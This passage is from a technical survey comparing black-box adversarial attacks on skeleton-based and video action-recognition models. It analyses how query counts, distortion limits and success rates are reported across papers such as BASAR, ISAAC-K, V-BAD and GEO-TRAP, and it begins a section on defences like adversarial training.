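### How much the attack depends on a surrogate

ISAAC-K is not purely query-based, because the attacker needs a trained surrogate before making the first query. However, the surrogate has an easier task than in a transfer attack, because it only has to identify the important joints, and the attacker uses queries to find the directions. Diao, Wu and Zhang (2025) found in *TASAR* that altered motions seldom transfer between skeleton recognisers, whose loss changes more abruptly than that of image classifiers. On images, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (*Boosting Ray Search*, 2025) relies more on a surrogate, using it to improve gradient estimates.

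Cao and colleagues compared the joints selected by eight models and found them similar, with ST-GCN closest to the others overall. They conclude that using another surrogate would make little difference. They again use cosine similarity, so the baseline for sets of 18 joints is the value for random sets, 0.72, rather than zero.

The results against ST-GCN suggest that a surrogate with the same architecture as the attacked recogniser helps ISAAC-K. On three-dimensional NTU 60 data, ISAAC-K's acceleration deviation is 0.88 against ST-GCN, where the architectures match, and 2.01 to 3.02 against the other five graph networks. ST-GCN was not unusually easy to attack with BASAR, which uses no surrogate. BASAR's deviation was 3.14 against ST-GCN and 2.87 to 4.36 against the others. ISAAC-K's ST-GCN figures are therefore a poor guide to attacks on an unknown model.

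Obtaining a suitable surrogate may also require queries. If a recogniser used 30 joints instead of the usual 25, Cao and colleagues would adapt an existing model and train it to imitate the recogniser's outputs. The attacker would have to query the recogniser to collect those outputs, and the reported averages don't include these queries. An attacker without a surrogate could still pick joints at random, which makes the attack purely query-based but somewhat less efficient.

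### How large a change of 0.4 is

Cao and colleagues say it is common practice to rescale coordinates to between 0 and 1, and they require altered motions to stay in that range. Their limit of 0.4 is therefore 40% of the range and eight times the limit Chen and Gu used for ImageNet pictures.

The limit's size in centimetres depends on the rescaling. If the range from 0 to 1 covers two metres, a wrist may move 80 centimetres along each axis, or 1.39 metres diagonally. If it covers a four-metre room, the wrist may move twice as far. Even if the coordinates were in metres, the limit would allow a diagonal shift of 69 centimetres, enough to move a cup from the mouth to the waist. The bone correction does not prevent such shifts, because it restricts bone lengths but lets every bone turn freely.

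Many altered motions stay well below the limit. One example from Cao and colleagues has a largest change of 0.17, or 34 centimetres on the two-metre scale. They set the limit at 0.4 because higher limits added little to the success rate and lowered the average naturalness rating to below "neutral".

They also defend limiting each coordinate separately by noting that the cube contains every motion within a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from the original, so a search of the cube can find stronger attacks. But the cube also contains motions about 127 times as far away, since changing all 16,200 selected coordinates by 0.4 gives a Euclidean distance of 51. This allowance may explain part of ISAAC-K's strength, although the adapted BASAR had the same limit. Judging how visible an attack is would require the largest change in centimetres for each successful motion, but the result tables give only acceleration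 deviation and the change in distance from the centre of the body.

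## How do query attacks work when the input is video?

A video clip contains far more numbers than a skeleton sequence, and it lacks the explicit body structure that an attacker can use to decide which numbers to change together. Most attacks on video recognisers therefore limit the search in advance to certain patterns of change, such as blocks of pixels or noise that drifts across the frame, and use queries to find how to combine them. Most are also score-based, meaning they need the recogniser's confidence as well as its label.

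### Estimating a gradient from pairs of scores

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, presented what they believed was the first black-box attack on video. They started from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that researchers had already used on images. The attacker wants to lower a loss L, such as the recogniser's confidence in the correct label. To estimate how L depends on each colour value in the clip x, the attacker draws a random pattern δ with one normally distributed number per value. The attacker then makes two queries, one with a small multiple σδ added to the clip and one with it subtracted. With n such pairs, the estimated gradient is

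ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [L(x + σδₖ) − L(x − σδₖ)] δₖ.

Suppose adding a pattern lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.91 and subtracting it raises the confidence to 0.95. The difference is −0.04, so the pattern enters the sum with a negative weight. The attacker then changes every colour value by a small fixed amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in ĝ, and starts the next round. Each value must stay within a set limit of its original.

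Without the pairs, this pattern would have a weight of 0.91, and every other pattern would have a weight close to 0.93. The random sum would obscure the small differences that matter. Subtracting the paired score removes the starting confidence and any effect of curvature that is the same in both directions.

If the loss is roughly linear near x, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + D)), where D is the number of colour values. Per query, this estimate is slightly less accurate than the one from labels alone, because each pair uses two queries. The main advantage of scores is that the attacker can start from the original clip and does not have to find the decision boundary.

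A clip of 32 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, has 4.8 million colour values, so 48 pairs give a cosine of 0.0032. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.0030 for a pixel-by-pixel estimate from 48 pairs. They expected video attacks to generally need about a hundred times as many queries as image attacks, which took roughly 10,000 to 100,000.

Their own pixel-by-pixel version did much better than that. Against I3D, a network that applies three-dimensional filters to stacks of frames, successful untargeted attacks averaged 3,167 to 11,571 queries, depending on the dataset, and targeted attacks 62,744 to 104,986. Limiting the change to each value separately probably explains part of this. If one input has 100 times as many values as another and a gradient of the same length, the cosine between its estimated and true gradients is ten times smaller. But changing every value by the same amount moves the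 larger input ten times as far, so each step lowers the loss by about as much for both inputs.

### Correcting the guesses of image models

In V-BAD, an attack by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker uses ordinary image classifiers, rather than random pixel patterns, to guess how to change the video. The attacker runs each frame through freely available classifiers and computes whether each colour value should go up or down to push the classifiers' internal features towards those of random noise. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses features from a video of the target class instead of noise.

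The attacker next divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid of patches and uses NES to estimate one weight per patch. A negative weight reverses all the guesses in that patch. For a clip of 32 frames, the attacker estimates 2,048 weights instead of millions of colour values. Each round uses 24 pairs of queries.

The guesses alone had a cosine of −0.0003 with the true gradient, so they were useless as an estimate of it. The patch weights raised the cosine to 0.0047. The image models therefore seem to supply the fine pattern within each patch, while the queries determine which patches to reverse. Applying the formula above to 2,048 weights suggests that the patterns V-BAD can produce capture about 4% of the gradient's length, compared with about 2% for 2,048 random patterns.

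The attack needs the top label and its confidence. With changes of up to 5% of the colour range, every untargeted attack on I3D succeeded, and the average query counts were less than a third of those for the pixel-by-pixel version:

- **UCF-101** (YouTube clips of 101 actions): 3,642
- **HMDB-51** (clips of 51 actions): 1,152
- **Kinetics-400:** 1,012

Targeted attacks on I3D averaged 34,260 to 60,687 queries and succeeded on at least 96.8% of clips. They need more queries than untargeted attacks partly because the attacker sees the model's confidence in the target label only when that label is the top prediction. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the target class and gradually reduces how far it may differ from the original clip, much as the Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original.

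### Leaving most of the clip unchanged

*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search by changing only parts of some frames. Its attack extends the Opt attack but also uses the confidence in the top label to rank the frames, so it is not purely hard-label.

The attacker starts with the difference between the original clip and a clip from another class. To test how much each frame matters, the attacker restores one frame at a time to the original. If the model still gives the wrong label with high confidence, that frame is a good candidate to leave unchanged. The attacker leaves frames unchanged in order of this confidence, highest first, as long as the average change to the clip stays below a bound. Within the remaining frames, an image-processing routine marks the most conspicuous regions, which cover 60% of the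 frame in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on C3D, another network with three-dimensional filters, and LRCN, which extracts features from single frames and combines them with a recurrent network. Across UCF-101 and HMDB-51, untargeted attacks took a median of 8,422 to 13,312 queries, 27% to 32% fewer than the Opt attack on whole clips. Targeted attacks took a median of 144,918 to 399,655 queries. As with BASAR, all attacks succeeded by design, because they began with a mislabelled clip and had no fixed limit on the size of the change.

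Most of the reduction in queries came from selecting regions, which the attacker can do without any queries. Choosing frames takes many queries, and in targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, doing this alone raised the median number of queries from 207,945 to 313,229. Selecting regions as well lowered the median to 167,217, but the average change inside the altered areas was then 15.5 colour levels out of 255, compared with 9.1 for the Opt attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that the restricted search gets stuck and stops early, so some of the skipped queries would have made the change smaller.

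*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) avoids this slow ranking by training an agent to pick the frames. It also estimates only the sign of the gradient, as Sign-OPT does, to save queries.

### Noise that follows the movement

Unlike the patch and key-frame methods, *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the way pixels move from frame to frame, building this movement into the random patterns. The attacker first computes a motion map, which records how far the image content at each pixel moves horizontally and vertically. This takes no queries, because the attacker has the clip.

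The attack then uses the two motion values as coordinates in a frame of random noise. If the pixel at (1, 1) has the motion (4, 5), it receives the noise value at (4, 5). Pixels with the same motion in a frame therefore receive the same noise, so an arm that moves as one piece gets a single value, different from that of a still background.

The attack also keeps a running estimate of the gradient from round to round, whereas NES starts afresh each time. It updates the estimate with a single pair of queries before each change to the clip, and a third query checks the label. An earlier image attack called Bandits introduced the idea of reusing gradient information from previous rounds.

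Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on UCF-101, allowing changes of up to 3% of the colour range and up to 60,000 queries. TSN2D is a recogniser built from two-dimensional image filters.

| Attack | Queries, I3D | Success, I3D | Queries, TSN2D | Success, TSN2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on all pixels | 23,531 | 69.2% | 41,328 | 34.7% |
| Bandits on all pixels | 10,590 | 89.1% | 24,890 | 66.3% |
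| V-BAD | 8,819 | 97.0% | 17,638 | 91.1% |
| Motion-Excited Sampler | 4,748 | 98.0% | 5,353 | 99.0% |

These averages count each failure as 60,000 queries, whereas Jiang and colleagues left failures out. Without failures, NES would average about 7,300 queries on I3D and 6,100 on TSN2D, compared with about 3,600 and 4,800 for the Motion-Excited Sampler. The attacks differ more in how often they succeed. V-BAD's count is probably higher than in 2019 because of both the tighter limit and the treatment of failures.

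The dataset affects the number of queries needed about as much as the method does. On Something-Something V2, which shows people handling objects, the Motion-Excited Sampler needed only 592 queries against I3D and 244 against TSN2D. I3D labelled 50% of these clips correctly before any attack, compared with 94% on UCF-101.

The results also depend on whether the recogniser returns raw scores or the probabilities computed from them. In a test on 30 UCF-101 categories, attacks on I3D that used raw scores always succeeded and averaged 6,876 queries. Attacks that used probabilities succeeded 90% of the time and averaged 13,217 queries.

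To test whether the movement mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced the motion maps with artificial ones. On Kinetics-400, the average number of queries for I3D rose from 3,089 to at least 8,610. They concluded that the real pattern of movement was the key factor. But the artificial maps gave neighbouring pixels different addresses, so they also destroyed the blocks of equal noise. Using the motion map of an unrelated video would have kept the blocks and changed only the movement.

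### Noise that shifts and zooms

*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on this point because its attack, GEO-TRAP, ignores the movement in the clip. In each round, the attacker draws one frame of random noise and copies it for every frame of the clip. The attacker then shifts and zooms each copy by random amounts, which takes three numbers per frame. For a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, this means drawing 37,680 random numbers instead of the 602,112 needed for separate noise in every frame. Allowing rotation and skew as well, with up to six numbers per frame, tended to increase the number of queries.

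The gradient search is otherwise the same as in the Motion-Excited Sampler. Li and colleagues compared the two attacks, along with the key-frame attack of Wei and colleagues, on UCF-101 and on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures. They allowed GEO-TRAP and the Motion-Excited Sampler to change each colour value by up to 10 out of 255. SlowFast and TPN are recognisers that process a clip at several speeds. The table gives average queries for untargeted attacks, with success rates in brackets:

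| Dataset | Recogniser | Key frames and regions | Motion-Excited Sampler | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | C3D | 4,699 (99.0%) | 4,549 (99.0%) | 1,602 (100%) |
| Jester | SlowFast | 3,572 (98.1%) | 1,906 (100%) | 521 (100%) |
| Jester | TPN | 4,679 (82.0%) | 6,269 (91.3%) | 3,315 (92.4%) |
| Jester | I3D | 4,248 (98.1%) | 3,029 (99.4%) | 1,599 (100%) |
| UCF-101 | C3D | 5,206 (70.2%) | 14,336 (81.6%) | 11,490 (86.2%) |
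| UCF-101 | SlowFast | 3,507 (87.2%) | 4,673 (97.2%) | 1,547 (98.8%) |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 6,539 (71.8%) | 20,369 (75.8%) | 17,716 (76.1%) |
| UCF-101 | I3D | 6,949 (84.7%) | 7,400 (94.4%) | 4,887 (97.4%) |

GEO-TRAP beat the Motion-Excited Sampler in every row of the table. This suggests that noise with some regular structure over time helps an attacker, even if it doesn't match the movement in the clip.

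The low query counts for the key-frame attack on UCF-101 are misleading. The attack failed on 29.8% of clips against C3D. If each failure had used the full 60,000 queries, the average would have been at least 17,880 instead of 5,206. The failed attacks must have either stopped early or been left out of the average. The key-frame attack also had no limit on how much it could change a colour value.

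Targeted attacks still needed many queries. In the easiest case, C3D on Jester, GEO-TRAP always succeeded and averaged 6,198 queries. In the hardest case, TPN on UCF-101, it succeeded on 40% of clips and averaged 141,629 queries.

### A substitute trained on different videos

*Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) combines a transfer attack with a small number of hard-label queries. Transfer attacks usually assume that the attacker can train a surrogate model on the same dataset as the attacked recogniser. Gupta and colleagues trained their surrogates on UCF-101 or HMDB-51 and attacked recognisers trained on Kinetics-400 or Something-Something V2.

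The attacker does not need the recogniser's training videos or its full list of labels, but the datasets' classes overlap. Kinetics-400 has an exact or near match for 70 of the 101 classes in UCF-101. In the main test, the surrogate and the attacked recogniser also had the same architecture.

For each query, the attacker picks a random direction in the surrogate's feature space, at right angles to the clip's own features and to every direction already tried. The features are the numbers from which the surrogate computes the label. The attacker changes each colour value by up to 4 out of 255, up or down, to push the features away from that direction, then submits the result. If the label is still correct, the attacker tries another direction. The attacker uses the answers only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next direction. Requiring right angles, rather than allowing any random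 direction, raised the share of clips fooled only from 31.3% to 32.9%.

The table shows the drop in correctly labelled clips as a share of the clips labelled correctly before the attack. The surrogate model in these tests was trained on UCF-101.

| Queries allowed | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 32.8% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 34.7% | 15.6% |

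On Kinetics-400, most of the benefit of querying comes within the first ten queries. With 100 queries, the attack fooled two transformers on only 13.5% and 9.4% of clips. Gupta and colleagues also report a higher "attack success rate", 57.4% for ten queries on Kinetics-400, but this includes clips that the recogniser had mislabelled before the attack. From their figures, these made up about 40% of all clips.

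They write that fewer than a dozen queries achieve fooling rates similar to those that earlier query-based attacks reached with thousands. Their experiments do not establish this because they do not include V-BAD, the Motion-Excited Sampler or GEO-TRAP. In its own tests, GEO-TRAP fooled models on 76% to 100% of clips, though it had access to the models' scores and could change each colour value two and a half times as much.

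### Attacks since 2025

*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) narrows the search further. It treats the clip as a four-dimensional array of width, height, colour and time, and looks for changes with a simple structure in all four. In the simplest such pattern, each entry is the product of four numbers, one each for its column, row, colour and frame. A pattern for a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels then needs only 243 numbers. Adding several patterns together allows more complicated changes.

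Haghjooei and Rezghi claim that TenAd succeeds more often and with fewer queries than the leading earlier methods, so the query counts from 2019 to 2021 are better treated as a baseline than as the current record. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes high query counts as a problem for attacks that reduce the dimensions of the data. *FeatureFool* (2025) proposes avoiding queries altogether by using feature maps, the internal outputs of a network.

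### Reaching the skeleton through the video

An attacker who cannot change the extracted joint positions could change the video so that the pose estimator gets them wrong. Mroczek and Kepski (2026) tested this approach in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*. Their attack adds noise to each video frame and uses the joint positions returned by the pose estimator as feedback. It does not use the action label, so a wrong label is a side effect of a wrong pose.

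The measure of success is object keypoint similarity,

OKS = Σ mᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²κᵢ²) / Σ mᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the distance between joint i's original and new positions, s is the size of the person, κᵢ is a tolerance for that joint, and mᵢ is 1 for visible joints and 0 for others. Two identical poses have an OKS of 1.

The search resembles the Boundary Attack. The attacker starts from a frame with strong noise and tries 30 sideways moves that leave the amount of noise unchanged. The attacker then picks the move with the lowest OKS, adds a small step at right angles to it, and repeats this process 15 times. The search on each new frame starts from the noise found for the previous one. The limit is 902 queries per frame, or 270,600 for a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second. Mroczek and Kepski do not report the average number of queries.

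The attack is called decision-based, but joint coordinates give the attacker much more information than a label because they change gradually as the noise changes.

Mroczek and Kepski tested four pose estimators on Penn Action, a dataset of 15 sports actions, and passed the resulting poses to an action recogniser called PoseC3D. They compared the attack with random noise that had the same query budget:

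| Pose estimator | Accuracy, original video | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 78.06% | 72.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 72.38% | 66.30% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 72.53% | 69.87% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 65.33% | 57.87% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, but random noise accounts for much of the drop with the two YOLO-Pose models. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 7.5 points more than random noise did.

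Much of the loss in pose accuracy came from errors in the software that locates the person before the joints are estimated. With ResNet-50, the number of frames per video in which this software failed to find the person rose from about 5 to 16. When Mroczek and Kepski supplied the person's location from the original frames, OKS fell by 0.054 instead of 0.132.

When several people appeared in a video, the experiment used the correct location from the dataset to choose whose pose to use. This helped the recogniser, because a working system would not have that information. However, PoseC3D had not been trained on Penn Action, which may have made it easier to mislead. The experiment covered 35% of the test videos.

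The noise may also be visible. It changed colour values by about 8 levels out of 255 on average, and the altered frames scored only 0.68 to 0.71 on SSIM, an image-similarity measure on which identical frames score 1. Mroczek and Kepski describe the changes as visually limited but did not ask viewers whether they noticed them.

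## How many queries does an attack on skeletons need?

Published average query counts for the same attack on the same recogniser and dataset differ by a factor of more than fifty. For untargeted BASAR attacks on ST-GCN with NTU 60, Diao and colleagues reported an average of 7,337 queries per motion in 2024, while Cao and colleagues reported 135 in 2025. The gap arises mainly because Diao and colleagues let BASAR keep improving a motion that the recogniser already mislabelled, whereas Cao and colleagues counted only the queries needed to get within a set distance of the original.

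### BASAR's own figures

The appendix to the journal version of the BASAR article gives average queries per motion, with the average time on a computer with one graphics card:

| Dataset | Recogniser | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | ST-GCN | 3,636 (4 min) | 8,862 (15 min) |
| HDM05 | MS-G3D | 3,722 (6 min) | 9,111 (16 min) |
| HDM05 | SGN | 974 (4 min) | 277 (3 min) |
| NTU 60 | ST-GCN | 7,337 (12 min) | 15,724 (16 min) |
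| NTU 60 | MS-G3D | 14,640 (18 min) | 23,227 (30 min) |
| NTU 60 | SGN | 623 (5 min) | 260 (4 min) |
| Kinetics-400 | ST-GCN | 7,167 (28 min) | 15,234 (41 min) |
| Kinetics-400 | MS-G3D | 7,190 (29 min) | 15,416 (56 min) |
| Kinetics-400 | SGN | 228 (10 min) | 180 (8 min) |

Most of the average query counts for ST-GCN and MS-G3D depend mainly on how many iterations Diao and colleagues allowed. The limit for untargeted attacks was 500 iterations on HDM05, 1,000 on Kinetics-400 and 2,000 on NTU 60. For targeted attacks, it was 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 respectively. Ten of the twelve averages for these two recognisers are between 7 and 9 queries per allowed iteration, so most runs probably reached or came close to the limit.

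Query counts are a poor guide to how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones. Against ST-GCN on HDM05, a targeted attack took 2.4 times as many queries, but it was also allowed twice as many iterations. The position deviation of the final motions reflects the difficulty much more clearly, rising from 0.13 for untargeted attacks to 4.97 for targeted ones.

The two exceptions are the attacks on ST-GCN with NTU 60. The untargeted attack averaged only 3.7 queries per allowed iteration, compared with 7.3 for MS-G3D, so many runs probably reached the stopping distance early. The final motions had the same average position deviation (0.08) for both recognisers, so BASAR needed about twice as many queries to get equally close on MS-G3D. The query counts on HDM05 can't be compared this way. They are nearly equal because both searches used up their iterations, but the final deviation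 was almost six times as large for MS-G3D.

The times include the projection solver, which runs on the attacker's computer and makes no queries. Attacking the 1,200 NTU 60 motions that Diao and colleagues used would take ten days on one machine for a single recogniser, at 12 minutes per motion. They considered attacking the whole test set too slow, so they started with a small sample and enlarged it until the results stabilised.

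### Why SGN's counts are so low

SGN took the fewest queries to fool, but BASAR's results against it were much further from the originals. On NTU 60, an untargeted attack took 623 queries, less than a tenth of the figure for ST-GCN. The search is supposed to stop when the distance falls below 0.1, yet the average position deviation was 0.28 on NTU 60 and 11.53 on HDM05.

These runs ended early because the search stalled, which happens when BASAR's step size λ falls below 10⁻¹⁰. In Diao and colleagues' plots of distortion against the number of queries, the attack converged sooner on SGN than on ST-GCN and MS-G3D.

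With the same number of queries, RayS with projection reached a position deviation of 0.07 against SGN on NTU 60, a quarter of BASAR's, so the stall does not mean that SGN is hard to fool.

The SGN counts are also hard to reconcile with the published settings. With λ starting at 0.2 and falling by 10% at a time, BASAR would stop only after just over 200 reductions. Each reduction follows five trial motions, so this would take more than 1,000 queries, but all six SGN averages are lower. The first projection on NTU 60 is also not due until iteration 250, and 623 queries would cover only about 100 iterations. Yet projection cut the average bone-length error for SGN on that dataset from 28.00% to 11.11%.

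One possible explanation is that the program submits the five trial motions together and counts them as one query. In that case, the true number of labels could be up to five times the reported number for every recogniser in the table. Another possible explanation is that the program reduces λ faster and projects more often than the article describes.

### BASAR and ISAAC-K under the same limits

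Cao and colleagues compared BASAR with ISAAC-K on 500 randomly chosen motions from each dataset. Both attacks could make up to 2,000 queries per motion and change any coordinate by at most 0.4. BASAR was adapted to measure distance by the largest change to any coordinate.

The table gives their average queries per successful untargeted attack, with success rates in brackets. The "all attacks" columns also include failed attacks, counting each as 2,000 queries. These averages are upper limits, because a search that stalls may stop before using its full budget. All the NTU skeletons here are three-dimensional.

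| Dataset | Recogniser | BASAR, successes | BASAR, all attacks | ISAAC-K, successes | ISAAC-K, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU 60 | ST-GCN | 135 (93%) | 265 | 20 (100%) | 20 |
| NTU 60 | MS-G3D | 92 (89%) | 302 | 27 (99%) | 47 |
| NTU 60 | Hyperformer | 49 (64%) | 752 | 28 (89%) | 245 |
| NTU 60 | SkateFormer | 94 (60%) | 856 | 75 (88%) | 306 |
| NTU 120 | ST-GCN | 117 (98%) | 155 | 23 (100%) | 23 |
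| NTU 120 | MS-G3D | 124 (75%) | 593 | 35 (98%) | 75 |
| NTU 120 | Hyperformer | 177 (80%) | 541 | 22 (88%) | 259 |
| NTU 120 | SkateFormer | 114 (75%) | 586 | 48 (83%) | 380 |
| NW-UCLA | TD-GCN | 193 (58%) | 952 | 23 (91%) | 201 |
| NW-UCLA | LA-GCN | 320 (64%) | 925 | 32 (100%) | 32 |
| NW-UCLA | Hyperformer | 205 (71%) | 726 | 32 (91%) | 209 |
| NW-UCLA | SkateFormer | 329 (14%) | 1,766 | 50 (97%) | 108 |

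ISAAC-K succeeded more often and used fewer queries in every row. But query counts that leave out failed attacks are misleading about which recognisers are easy to attack. On NTU 60, BASAR's successful attacks took 49 queries against the transformer Hyperformer and 135 against ST-GCN, but more than a third of the attacks on Hyperformer failed. With failures included, attacking Hyperformer took nearly three times as many queries as attacking ST-GCN.

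Counting failed attacks can also reduce ISAAC-K's advantage. Against Hyperformer on NTU 120, BASAR used eight times as many queries as ISAAC-K per successful attack, but only about twice as many per attempted attack, because ISAAC-K also failed on 12% of motions.

BASAR did worst against SkateFormer on NW-UCLA, where it succeeded on 14% of motions. ISAAC-K fooled SkateFormer on 97% under the same limits, so BASAR's low rate is not evidence that SkateFormer is robust. ISAAC-K may have had an advantage, because the surrogate that chose its joints on NW-UCLA was also SkateFormer. But it did nearly as well or better against the other three recognisers on that dataset, so the matching architecture is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two attacks.

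Cao and colleagues also concluded that two-dimensional skeletons are easier to attack because they have fewer joints. ISAAC-K's results support this, since its successful attacks on graph networks took 17 to 24 queries in two dimensions and 20 to 43 in three. BASAR also averaged fewer queries in two dimensions, but it succeeded against CTR-GCN on NTU 120 only 60% of the time, compared with 93% in three dimensions. With failures included, the two-dimensional attack needed up to 822 queries and the three-dimensional one up to 240.

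Cao and colleagues also compared targeted versions of BASAR and ISAAC-K on two-dimensional data. Leaving out failures is even more misleading here. BASAR's successful attacks on MS-G3D with NTU 60 averaged 6.2 queries, but only 6% of its attacks succeeded, probably those whose randomly chosen starting motion was already suitable. ISAAC-K averaged between 14.6 and 15.9 queries in eight of ten comparisons, about as many as one binary search takes. Most of its successes therefore probably came from the starting direction, before it had flipped any signs.

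### Why the averages differ by a factor of fifty

Leaving failed attacks out of the average explains only a small part of the gap on ST-GCN. Counting every failed attack at its full budget would raise BASAR's average from 135 to 265 queries, still about 28 times lower than the 7,337 that Diao and colleagues reported.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from where the search stops. Cao and colleagues scale coordinates to between 0 and 1, so two recordings differ by at most 1 in any coordinate. This means a motion 60% of the way from the starting recording to the original is always within the limit of 0.4. BASAR succeeds as soon as one such motion still gets a wrong label, and in the original version its first move covers 95% of the distance. A few more attempts with smaller steps may be enough.

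Diao and colleagues would treat the same blend as an early stage of the search. Their attack, BASAR, then improves the motion by exploring sideways, moving closer and repairing the skeleton until it reaches a much smaller distance, stalls or runs out of iterations. Viewers in the 2025 study found the adapted BASAR's motions much less natural than unaltered ones, which Cao and colleagues attribute to their changes to the attack. The 135 queries therefore do not produce motions of the quality that viewers judged in 2021.

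Other differences could also matter. The two groups attacked separately trained versions of ST-GCN and drew different samples of motions. Diao and colleagues measured distance across all coordinates, so their search could continue because of many small changes, whereas Cao and colleagues measured only the largest change. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

Under the same limits, BASAR needs about 7 times as many queries as ISAAC-K for successful attacks on ST-GCN, and at most about 13 times as many when failures are included. The ratio of over 360 between BASAR's 7,337 queries and ISAAC-K's 20 is not a fair measure of efficiency because the limits differed. The smaller ratios apply only to a distance limit of 0.4 and a budget of 2,000 queries. BASAR was designed to keep improving the motion over thousands of queries, and neither paper tests whether ISAAC-K would still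 need fewer at a much smaller distance.

### Trading queries for quality

An attacker can usually improve the result by making more queries, accepting a larger change or tolerating more failures. BASAR always has a mislabelled motion, so more queries only reduce the distortion. In Diao and colleagues' curves, the motion keeps improving for longer on ST-GCN and MS-G3D than on SGN. Each improvement generally takes more queries than the last, as in the flat-boundary calculation for gradient signs.

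BASAR's later iterations may do more to reduce bone-length error than to bring the skeleton closer to the original. In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran BASAR for 500 iterations on NTU 60 against SkeletonCLR, a recogniser built around ST-GCN. The average position deviation was 0.09 and the bone-length error was 8.5%. Diao and colleagues had obtained 0.08 and 4.82% with up to 2,000 iterations against ST-GCN. The comparison is only suggestive, because SkeletonCLR learns its features from unlabelled motions and its input may be prepared differently.

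Cao and colleagues cap the distortion and the budget and measure the success rate. Their curves for ISAAC-K show success rising steeply as the permitted change increases, then levelling off at about 0.4. An attacker who needs a less visible change would therefore have to accept a lower success rate or look for a better search method.

Average distortion is also hard to compare when success rates differ. Against SkateFormer on NTU 60, ISAAC-K had a higher acceleration deviation than BASAR, but it succeeded on 88% of motions and BASAR on only 60%. The ISAAC-K average therefore includes motions on which BASAR failed, and these may have needed larger changes. Comparing distortion only on motions where both attacks succeeded would avoid this problem.

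### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would fix the permitted distortion and give the success rate at several query budgets, because the average query count depends partly on the budget when failures are counted at the full budget. Against Hyperformer on NTU 60, ISAAC-K averages up to 245 queries with failures counted at 2,000. Successful attacks averaged 28 queries, so at most 14% of them can have taken more than 200. If the attacker gave up after 200 queries instead, it would still succeed on at least 76% of motions, and the average over all attacks would be at most 47.

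Cao and colleagues plotted success against queries for different versions of ISAAC-K, but they reported a comparison with BASAR only at 2,000 queries. Diao and colleagues came closer to a matched test by giving RayS the same number of queries as BASAR and setting a fixed limit on each coordinate, but they did not report how many of BASAR's results met that limit.

The count should include every label the attacker obtains, including those obtained while searching for a first mislabelled motion. This matters most in targeted attacks. According to Cao and colleagues, the original BASAR could guarantee success by replacing the starting motion until the recogniser assigned it to the target class. Each replacement needs a query to check its label. In their own comparison, Cao and colleagues drew one starting motion at random, and BASAR's success rate fell to between 5% and 30%.

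Projection adds queries too, because BASAR has to check the label after each repair and sometimes undo part of it. Neither group reports these queries separately, so it is unclear how much of the total comes from keeping the skeleton plausible. A method that submits several motions at once should likewise count each one as a query.

Mroczek and Kepski's 2026 attack on pose estimation is a useful model. They state the budget as 2 + 2KN queries per frame, where K is the number of rounds and N is the number of sideways moves tried in each round, and they compare the attack with random noise given the same budget. An equally simple baseline for skeletons would blend the original with randomly chosen recordings and submit each blend that stays within the distance limit. If this baseline often worked in about 100 queries, BASAR's low average query counts in 2025 would be due more to the generous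 limit than to its search.

Researchers still often report iterations instead of queries, although the number of queries per iteration differs between attacks. In BASAR, 2,000 iterations can take more than 12,000 queries, while the diffusion-based attack of Chang and colleagues queries the recogniser for at most one label per round. Chen and colleagues report an iteration limit and the final distortion for BASAR, but no query counts. They treat greater distortion as evidence of a more robust recogniser. This can be misleading because a search that stalls early also leaves a heavily distorted motion, as the SGN results show.

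## Which defences make querying less effective?

One kind of defence against query attacks moves the decision boundary away from natural motions, so that an attacker has to change a motion more before its label changes. The other interferes with the search, either by making the classifier's outputs unreliable or by detecting the queries. BASAR succeeds on every motion by design, so researchers usually judge the first kind of defence by how far BASAR's adversarial motions are from the originals after a fixed number of iterations.

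### Training on attacked motions

Adversarial training, in which the model learns to give attacked motions their original labels, often lowers accuracy on unaltered motions. Diao and colleagues attribute the loss to altered motions that lie far from anything a body could do. In 2022 they proposed mixed manifold adversarial training (MMAT), which treats altered motions on and off the manifold separately. It minimises

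w₁ ℓ(x) + w₂ ℓ(x_on) + w₃ ℓ(x_off), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1,

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, x is the original motion, x_on is an altered version on the manifold and x_off is one that ignores the manifold. Diao and colleagues expected the on-manifold motions to act like extra recordings and raise accuracy, and the more extreme off-manifold motions to make the model harder to fool.

They trained one version on motions from BASAR, with and without projection, and the other on motions from SMART, the white-box attack that Wang and colleagues designed in 2021, with and without its terms for natural movement. They then attacked both with BASAR for 500 iterations without projection. The table gives the results on HDM05, alongside those for TRADES and MART, two adversarial training methods designed for images. A larger position deviation means a better defence.

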